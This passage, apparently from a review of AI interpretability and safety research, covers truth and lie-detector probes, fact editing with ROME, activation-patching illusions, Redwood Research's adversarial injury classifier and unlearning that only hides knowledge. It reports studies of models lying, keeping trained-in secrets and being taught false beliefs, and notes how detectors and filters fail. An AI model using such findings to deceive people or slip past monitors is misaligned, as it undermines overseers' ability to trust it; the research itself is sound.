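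Burns had expected a model to contain only a few features that look like truth, so a little extra information would be enough to pick out the right one. Roger trained 20 probes in sequence, each forbidden to use the directions found by the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, accuracy barely fell from one probe to the next or over the whole sequence. Burns replied that the 20 probes might all sort statements into the same two groups, which would make them one feature for practical purposes. Another of Roger's results supports this reading. Removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, left every later probe no better than chance.

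This exchange does not settle how many truth-like features there are, because these questions could not distinguish truth from common belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of those sets of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth.

### What survived

Later work overturned the claim that logical consistency identifies what a model knows. On ordinary datasets, though, researchers can often use unlabelled contrast pairs alone to find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Roger found that one CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, so the method did not depend only on quirks of individual datasets.

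*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that all the original experiments used training sets in which the two answers were equally common, and shows that the method can fail when they are not. Balancing the answers requires knowing them, so CCS may have relied on labels indirectly.

Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, a matrix problem with an exact solution, and got similar accuracy. Their version no longer depends on the random starting weights that made some of the Banana probes differ from others. This change would not by itself show that the feature CCS finds represents truth.

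Members of the Google DeepMind team were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help alignment, and 70% confident that other unsupervised methods based on consistency would not either. They said they would reconsider if someone showed that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters it simulates.

### Truth and deception probes in 2025 and 2026

Most recent probes use labels. Supervised linear probes are simple and remain strong, and they have outperformed sparse autoencoders in practical tests. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that existing truth probes rest on three flawed assumptions, and proposes a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. Much of the other work has moved from detecting falsehoods to detecting lies, which are harder to label because researchers must know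 what the model believed when it produced the answer.

A common way to label a model's lies is to compare its answers in two situations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie detectors on replies from the Liars' Bench dataset. It counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why such labels can be wrong. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and they found several other explanations for apparent lies.

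The model may be writing fiction rather than lying. In one widely used test, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene in which the agent snaps to attention and assures the president that all the documents are secure. Gemini models almost always returned to their normal identity when told to stop role-playing. The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, so calling it a lie seems wrong.

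Instructions can also cause false answers. In one part of Liars' Bench, the prompt includes a question about dangerous biology, states that the right answer will help the user make a weapon, and instructs the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user probably wouldn't disclose this. Smith and colleagues suggest that the wrong letter was Gemma's way of refusing while still obeying the instruction to give one letter. This was one model, and others might behave differently.

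Researchers can instead train a model to lie, but a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it with no belief either way. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of models built for such tests and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One model that was meant to secretly believe its user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

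The 13 models built for that study pass a stricter check. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one of them reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine word forms. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. The table gives the detectors' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.50. The middle column covers models that were only prompted to behave like the one in the bakery example.

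| Detector | Varied prompted lies | Prompted gender secret | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | near chance | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | near chance | 0.50 |

Two of the detectors failed on this kind of secret even when the model hadn't been trained to lie, so they evidently don't generalise well to it. The "did you lie?" probe worked on the prompted version, which suggests that training the behaviour into the model made it harder to detect. Some of the reply probe's failure comes from its threshold for classifying a reply as a lie, since it still ranked a random lie above a random honest reply about 75% of the time.

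In a well-known 2025 result, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, including Chughtai, reported a linear probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. *Did you lie?* later reported a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, which is still well above chance but much less reassuring.

The problem that Alice posed for CCS also affects supervised probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers checked by people. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when right and wrong answers from the same character were compared. When honest and dishonest answers come from different prompts, a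 probe can do well just by detecting which prompt was used.

*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It describes activations by their similarity to 48 shared reference points, so a probe built on one family of models can run on another. A probe built on Qwen detected deception in two other families, and transfer also held across languages and different ways of eliciting the lie. This is good evidence of a common signal in prompted deception, but the results for trained-in lies are a reason not to assume that the signal extends further.

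A language model that read the subject's written reasoning did best on the 13 trained liars, scoring 0.82. But the researchers could label a lie only if they could detect the belief behind it, so they kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed that belief. This gave the detector an advantage, because a model that lied without showing any sign of it in its reasoning would have been left out of the test.

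## Locating facts inside a model, and why the location did not guide editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a model stores a single fact and then change the fact there. Developers could use such a method to correct a model's errors without retraining it. The edits did well on the team's tests, which seemed to confirm that the team had found the right place. Within a year, other researchers found that edits work about as well in layers where the fact doesn't appear to be stored.

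### Causal tracing

Each layer in a language model of this kind has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier words to later ones, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each word separately. Both add their results to a list of numbers that the model carries from layer to layer for each word.

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". In the first run, the researchers record all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which obscures the subject of the sentence, so the model will probably answer wrongly. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the activations at one word and one layer to their values from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carried information needed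 for the answer. The researchers repeat the third run for every word and layer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last word of the subject ("Needle"), recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP output at that word recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

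The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. This conjecture got less attention than the tracing maps, but it helps explain why locating a fact did not guide editing.

### Editing a fact with ROME

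The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats part of an MLP layer as a lookup table. That part multiplies an input k (the key) by a weight matrix W to get an output v (the value). The key represents the subject, and the value represents the model's information about it.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers average the layer's activations for "Space Needle" over a number of short texts, which gives the key k\*. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. Finally, they change the weights so that the key produces the new value:

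Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying both sides by k\* gives Ŵk\* = v\*, as intended. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary and is meant to keep the change from disturbing other facts.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, to test such edits. An edit succeeded if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also tested rephrased sentences, and neighbouring subjects whose facts should have stayed the same.

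| GPT-2 XL | Edited sentence | Rephrased sentences | Neighbours still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training on one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three. When the team tried it at different layers and words, it worked best at the last word of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the strongest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

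### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

That comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores each individual fact, an edit to a fact about the Space Needle should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

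For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect at each layer as the share of the lost probability that restoring the layer recovered. In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so bringing it back to 0.462 would score 0.5. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine layers, one at a time, and measured how far the probability of the new, false answer rose towards 1.

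At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Edits worked slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from each piece of information:

| Information used | Share of variation explained |
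|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Somebody who knows which layer the edit will use gains almost nothing by also tracing the fact.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among facts for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from an artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

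These results are compatible with those of Meng and colleagues, because the middle layers can be the best place to edit on average even if tracing an individual fact doesn't show where to edit it. Tracing shows where information about the answer is present while the model processes a sentence, which need not be where a change to the weights would alter the answer. Since every layer adds to the same list of numbers, a strong enough addition at one layer can override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which is close to the original team's conjecture. This would also fit a 2026 finding, covered later, that facts run through several readable paths.

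Later work overturned the use of causal tracing to choose the layer for a particular edit, but the broader finding about the last word of the subject has held up better. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, and found the same site in the early-to-middle MLP layers at that word. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so they chose which layers to edit by testing them.

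Tracing may not consistently locate a single fact in the same layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20 for three sentences that all lead from the Eiffel Tower to Paris. These are only three examples, but they are a problem for any method that edits one layer. Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. The method in *Moir* (2026), for instance, edits six adjacent layers chosen by causal tracing.

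### A direction that works but that the model doesn't use

Hase and colleagues could only guess why edits succeed in the wrong layers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a possible mechanism while studying a technique related to causal tracing (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023).

Activation patching runs a model on one input, B, but replaces some of its activations with those from another input, A. If the model then answers as it would for A, the replaced activations seem to carry the difference between the two. Researchers can replace a whole layer or only the activations' position along one direction v, leaving everything else as it was:

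patched activations = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Here a and b are the activations for A and B, and v has length 1.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can mislead with a toy network, slightly simplified here. The network should output the number x it receives. A shortcut carries x directly to the output, past a layer with two neurons. The first neuron copies x but has no effect on the output. Twice the second neuron's value is added to the output, but that value is always 0. The layer therefore contributes nothing, and the output is x + 2 × 0 = x.

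Let B be the input 1 and A the input 5. The layer's activations are (1, 0) for B and (5, 0) for A. The direction halfway between the two neurons is v = (0.71, 0.71). A is at 3.54 along v and B is at 0.71, a gap of 2.83. Adding 2.83 × v to B's activations gives (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2).

| Replaced in the run on B | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0) | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 |
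| Second neuron | (1, 0) | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 |
| Both neurons | (5, 0) | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 |
| Halfway direction | (3, 2) | 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 |

Patching along the halfway direction produces exactly the output for A, as if the layer stored x there. But replacing the whole layer has no effect. The patch moves half of the difference between A and B from a neuron that doesn't affect the output to one that does but is normally inactive. The network never produces the resulting activations, (3, 2), on its own.

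Real MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the running list, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the next step.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, GPT-2 Small should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies partly on which name comes first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov's team used distributed alignment search, an optimisation method, to find directions that, when patched, would make the model choose the wrong name. They then removed the part of each direction that later components ignore and patched again, because the result is suspect if a direction works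 only because of that part.

| Patched in GPT-2 Small | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the running list after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

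A loss of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. The direction in the MLP behaved like the one in the toy network, while the direction in the running list passed the test. The search method can therefore find real structure, and Makelov and colleagues recommend using it on the running list, which later layers can't bypass. As a null model, they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction that worked, and its effect was even stronger.

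### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agreed that the directions Makelov et al. described are common, but saw them as a feature of how networks represent information.

The toy network can support this reading. Patching along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), changes the output from 1 to −3, so one could say that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel out, one adding 4 and the other subtracting 4. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because, by their argument, such a pair would exist in every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model, and because random weights produce the effect too.

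Wu and colleagues also argued that the test rejects real directions. In the original toy network, a third neuron carries x to the output in place of the shortcut, so the direction (0, 0, 1) is clearly real. Removing the part of it that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this new direction with the inputs above gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the real direction fails the test.

This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which changes the output to 5. But the same calculation also gives 5 for the illusory direction in the three-neuron network, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions there. It works in the two-neuron version, where the signal bypasses the layer, as Makelov and colleagues believe it does in GPT-2. The test therefore depends on knowing which parts of a model to treat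 as separate units, as they acknowledge.

Researchers also dispute the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% of answers changed as a failure to find anything, since they often see figures near 85% in their own work. They point out that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, this would count as a loss of about 50%, even though the model's answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three with effects this large would together change the answer.

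Wu and colleagues are right that the GPT-2 Small example is a weak demonstration of control over the model. But Makelov and colleagues make the stronger case about what the model normally does. If patching a direction works in a layer with random weights, and replacing the whole layer does nothing, the patch is poor evidence that the model uses that layer. Both teams' results are a reason to check more than whether a patch changes the output.

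The same mechanism may explain ROME. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This means that a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was, though that isn't a fault in a method meant to change the model. Wu and colleagues criticized the team's other experiments on facts, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, but their criticism doesn't apply to this comparison.

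### How well edited models know their new facts

Meng and colleagues described ROME as a research tool and listed several limits. It edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, so a model taught that the Space Needle is in a different city does not learn that the city's landmark is the Space Needle. Volunteers also found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models edited by constrained training.

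Other researchers turned editing into a field of its own, with reported success rates near 100%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this success came from how the edits were scored. The usual tests fed the edited model the correct earlier words as it produced an answer, then cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let models write freely and had another model judge the answers, average success for six methods fell from about 96% to 38.5%. A corrected version of ROME scored 58.5% on the same questions. Two newer methods, GRACE and WISE, scored 1.2% and 21.6%, and often gave the right answer but then continued with wrong information. When the researchers made 1,000 edits to one model in sequence, average success fell to about 10%.

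Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models had learned a fact or only an association between two names. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then gave the model the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which a model that had learned the new fact should not complete with "English". On facts from CounterFact, a Llama model edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, completed 98.2% of the plain sentences and 69.4% of the negated ones with the new answer.

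On one of the four datasets, the Llama model gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated sentences, so Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a complete collapse of all nine methods on all four datasets. Some of the errors on the other datasets may also reflect a general difficulty with negation. Their other test avoids that problem by having the model judge whether a statement of the new fact is true or false. A Qwen model edited with MEMIT completed 93.4% of CounterFact sentences with the new answer, but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements correctly.

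The new fact also often fails to affect related facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to convince Llama 3.3 70B of false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery and an estimate of its maintenance budget. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a recent method in the same family as ROME, mostly failed to apply the claims in such tasks, and they abandoned the claims when challenged. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break descriptions several paragraphs long into the single-sentence facts it can handle.

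A method that doesn't try to locate the fact did much better. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the false claim as true. The models then usually applied the claim in related tasks and defended it through four rounds of debate with another model. The training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

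## A classifier trained to almost never fail: Redwood Research's injury project

This case concerns training, while the earlier ones concern what researchers can read from a model or change inside it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment lab founded in 2021, wanted to know whether a system can learn to avoid one kind of failure so reliably that it almost never happens. For its first project, Redwood built a filter meant to stop a story-writing model from ever describing an injury. After Redwood trained the filter on its mistakes, finding new ones took about twice as long. Redwood announced this as progress but acknowledged a few months later that the announcement had been misleading, although the main measurements stood.

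### Why injuries in stories

People can live with a chatbot's occasional mistakes, but a more powerful system might cause a catastrophe by failing once. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) were most worried about systems that misbehave deliberately. Such a system could fail so rarely that its developers would probably never see a failure in testing, or it could behave well until something showed that it was in real use. The team therefore measured how often the filter failed on ordinary stories and how hard it was for a person to find text that fooled it.

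Redwood Research used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and it fails if the fourth sentence introduces an injury or makes an existing one worse. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counts, including illness and death. People can recognise an injury in a story but can't write a precise rule for it, and the team expected the same to be true of real catastrophes. They also assumed that having people check every output would be too slow or expensive, so they needed a trained classifier.

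### The filter and the search for its mistakes

The story-writing model was a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, trained further on fan fiction. The classifier was a much smaller model that scored each proposed sentence from 0 to 1 for injury. The system drew sentences until one scored below a threshold, stopping after 100 attempts if none did.

Ziegler and colleagues set the filter to reject any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%. It rejected about a third of the proposed sentences, yet human raters thought the accepted ones were nearly as good as unfiltered ones. Maintaining quality was probably easier for stories than it would be for many other tasks, because a story can continue in many reasonable ways. Filan (2022) raised this point in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, and Ziegler agreed that such caution would probably reduce quality more in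 a task with fewer good answers.

The classifier was first trained on 166,210 story continuations that contractors had labelled. The team then used adversarial training, searching for the classifier's mistakes and training it on them. Contractors wrote 1,492 passages meant to describe an injury but still get a low score, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce another 12,514. Contractors also edited existing passages with software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, producing 4,904 more. Other contractors checked every passage, because many turned out not to contain an injury. The highlighting was a kind of saliency map, but it only had to suggest where to edit, and the classifier's new score showed immediately whether the edit had worked.

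### Failure rates before and after training

Any estimate of the whole system's failure rate has to account for repeated draws. In a scene where injuries are likely, the filter rejects one sentence after another, and each new draw gives it another chance to make a mistake.

Suppose half of all prompts are calm scenes, where the filter accepts every sentence and none describes an injury. The other half are battle scenes, where it accepts 5 of every 100 sentences and one of those 5 describes an injury. If researchers test 100 sentences of each kind, the filter accepts 105 and makes one mistake, a failure rate of about 1%. But in use, the system keeps generating sentences until the filter accepts one, so it will describe an injury in one battle scene out of five, which is 10% of all scenes.

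Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted sentence a weight of 1/p, where p is the share of sentences that the filter accepts for that prompt:

failure rate = (total weight of accepted sentences with an injury) / (total weight of all accepted sentences)

In the example, calm sentences have a weight of 1 and battle sentences have a weight of 20, so the formula gives the correct result, 20 / (100 + 100) = 10%.

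The team tested the filter on 100,033 new story continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. They also timed contractors looking for new mistakes.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated failure rate of the filtered system | 3.0 in 100,000 | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| Time to find a new mistake, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
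| Time to find a new mistake, without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences described an injury. The first classifier and its strict threshold reduced this roughly 800-fold before any adversarial training, so the project's most impressive number doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training, which the team set out to test.

The difference between 3.0 and 2.2 is not evidence of improvement either. The 95% intervals run from 0 to 7.0 and from 0 to 5.6, and the team thought even these were probably too narrow. If adversarial training had halved the true failure rate, the team could have expected about one missed injury instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. They also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where there are more mistakes to count, and found no meaningful difference.

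When a classifier fails this rarely, the labels become a problem too. Two contractors disagreed about 391 of the test sentences, and a third person had to settle them. By these labels, the final classifier had only two misses, and both were debatable. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good" when they last met, which could mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk.

The search times are better evidence that adversarial training had an effect. In the main test, contractors worked on four versions of the classifier in random order over 14 days. In the smaller test without the software, the time needed to fool the classifier rose by a factor of 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5. The final classifier also caught most of the texts that had fooled earlier versions, and texts that fooled it usually fooled the earlier versions too. Training therefore seems to have removed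 some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

Defences tested only against fixed attacks have tended to fail once people adapted their attacks, so the new searches matter more than the old texts. In those searches, a contractor using the software still needed less than half an hour to find a mistake. At the failure rate measured before adversarial training, someone reading the filtered stories at random would have to read about 33,000 sentences to find one. Mistakes can therefore be easy to find on purpose even when the failure rate on ordinary text is very low.

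An earlier, informal experiment had suggested that the software made people ten times as productive at finding mistakes, but the times from the direct comparison in the table imply a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

### The correction

Redwood's original announcement included the main figures, including the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes and the lack of improvement on ordinary stories. But it presented the work as progress towards techniques that might make AI systems substantially less likely to secretly pursue their own aims. A reader could easily conclude that the team had largely succeeded.

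By August 2022, Ziegler was telling Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". In September, he acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that the project had fallen well short of its goal of a system that never produced an injury as far as the team could tell. He wrote that the announcement's tone had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood made the same point in a note added to the announcement. In most of the earlier cases, other researchers had to publish the correction.

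Outside criticism still played a part. Several years later, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the paper, discussed the episode with Greenblatt on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. He recalled that many people had complained about the announcement and that Holden Karnofsky's criticism was the most helpful. He said Redwood was under pressure when it made the announcement because it was competing for staff with Anthropic, then a new company, and wanted to look strong and competent. He now thinks Redwood should have relied on high standards of accuracy to attract the right people.

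The correction left the paper's central finding in place. Ziegler and colleagues published the work in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and still reported that adversarial training made the classifier more robust to the kinds of attack used in training, without harming its performance on ordinary stories. Redwood withdrew the suggestion that this had brought it close to a system that could be trusted never to fail.

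### What the follow-up tests found

Two short follow-up experiments made the result look weaker. In the first, the team checked how well the classifier had learned from its roughly 6,000 human-made adversarial examples. Contractors had labelled most of the passages edited with the software as injurious. Yet at an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the edited passages held back from training as harmless. Training had evidently raised its scores for such passages slightly, enough to push many of them over a threshold of 0.002, but the classifier hadn't learned to recognise the injuries with any confidence.

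In the second, a researcher used the software to look for a flagrant mistake and found one in about 40 minutes. The text described a sudden, violent death, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as passages that only hinted at an injury. The doubling in search time therefore mainly measures how much harder borderline mistakes became to find, although clear mistakes would be more worrying in practice.

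Redwood had told the contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely noticeable. Ziegler's retrospective suggests rewarding them for finding the most flagrant mistakes instead. He had also told Filan that the definition of injury was too broad. He would rather have tested the system on a narrow set of clear injuries and trained it to avoid a wider set, to leave a margin of safety.

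Ziegler also thought the team should have retrained the classifier much more often. They updated it only once while contractors were using the final software, and many contractors found a simple tactic and kept repeating it. Frequent retraining would have stopped these tactics from working and forced contractors to search more widely. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of the texts these tactics produced. Some of the lie detectors described earlier may have had a similar problem, because they could do well by recognising the prompt that had produced a lie.

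The team also mistakenly trained the story-writing model on only the alphabetical beginning of its fan fiction archive, which held about 300 gigabytes. That part consisted largely of stories about a teenage spy called Alex Rider. By the time the team noticed, they had already collected labels for this model's sentences, so they carried on. Ziegler accepted that the failure rates on ordinary stories might therefore cover a rather narrow range of injuries.

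### Failing through ignorance

A deeper problem was that the classifier could fail because it didn't understand a scene. A larger model would probably have made fewer such mistakes, but this would have revealed little about alignment. Redwood worried about failures that require skill, such as an AI breaking into a data centre and feeding false information to its operators. A system capable of that already understands what it is doing, and the difficulty is preventing it from acting that way.

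Ziegler proposed a version of the task closer to this, in which only vividly described injuries would count and the team would train the story-writing model itself instead of a separate filter. A weak model would almost never write a vivid description of an injury by accident, so a model that wrote one would probably have some idea of what it was writing. The original experiment couldn't show whether training would then remove the failures, and that question is still open.

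For the same reason, the disappointing result is not strong evidence against adversarial training. Ziegler wrote that the team had not established a negative result either, because its own choices during training could explain the failure. The result does suggest that high reliability is hard to reach when a team makes many mistakes.

The team moved on to simpler tasks in which a program can check every answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* mentions Ziegler's suggestion of a classifier that decides whether a string of brackets is properly matched. These tasks are further from real catastrophes, but researchers can run many more rounds of search and retraining when they don't have to wait for people to label the results.

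The injury project seems to have had little influence on later filters, even though some of them use a similar cycle of attack and retraining. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez whether the paper had helped with Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen a chatbot's conversations for dangerous material, and learned that it had not helped much. Shlegeris now wishes Redwood had assumed that its first attempt at this kind of research would probably go badly, and had begun with a one-month project.

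## Unlearning methods that hid knowledge instead of removing it

Redwood's filter caught injuries after the story-writing model had written them, so the model could still describe an injury as well as before. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, which would leave nothing to filter. Several teams reported doing this with little damage to the model's other abilities, but later tests showed that much of the knowledge was usually still there.

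Language models learn from huge collections of internet text, which include copyrighted books, personal data and information that could help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model answer anyway. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, so the most thorough solution would be to delete the unwanted text and train a new model from scratch, but this takes a lot of computation. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) puts the processor time for training even a small version of Meta's Llama 2 at over 184,000 hours, compared with about one hour for its unlearning method.

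### Why hidden and erased knowledge can get the same score

At first, researchers scored unlearning by checking whether a model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing on questions about the unwanted topic and stayed about the same on other topics.

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 out of 100 questions on a topic, each with four options. One unlearning method erases the knowledge, so the model guesses and gets about 25 right. Another method leaves the knowledge in place but adds a final step that changes every answer on this topic to "A". If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, this model also gets 25 right. The scores differ only when somebody bypasses the final step, which brings the second model back to 80 while the first stays at about 25.

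Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, which nobody could work out from general knowledge. The answer is 1948. Imagine a world in which it was 1949, and in which developers trained a model and then unlearned the fact in the same way. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights give no clue to which world they came from. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and U(θ) for the weights afterwards, the condition is

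I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. If both years were equally likely beforehand, I is one bit when the weights determine the answer and zero when they no longer contain the fact. Researchers can't calculate I for a real network. They can only try to extract the fact, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that it is gone.

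### The model that forgot Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich, at Microsoft, tried to make a Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. They found that simply reversing the usual training, so that each correct next word became less likely, worked badly. On a line like "Hello. My name is Harry", it would mostly damage the model's understanding of "my name is". If training made "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model would switch to "Hermione".

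They needed to know what a model that had never read the books would write instead, and they estimated this in two ways. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it bring up Harry Potter even more readily. Any word that this reinforced copy favoured more than the original did was probably specific to the books, so they marked it down:

generic score = baseline − α · max(0, reinforced − baseline)

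The baseline score is the one the original model gives a possible next word, the reinforced score is the one the copy gives it, and α is a positive constant. In an invented example, the text is "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was". The original model scores "Harry" 6 and "John" 5, and the copy scores them 9 and 4. If α is 1, "Harry" drops to 6 − (9 − 6) = 3 and "John" stays at 5, so training pushes the model towards "John".

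This didn't always work, so they also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions from the books with neutral replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They recorded how the model continued the translated text and trained it to continue the original text in the same way.

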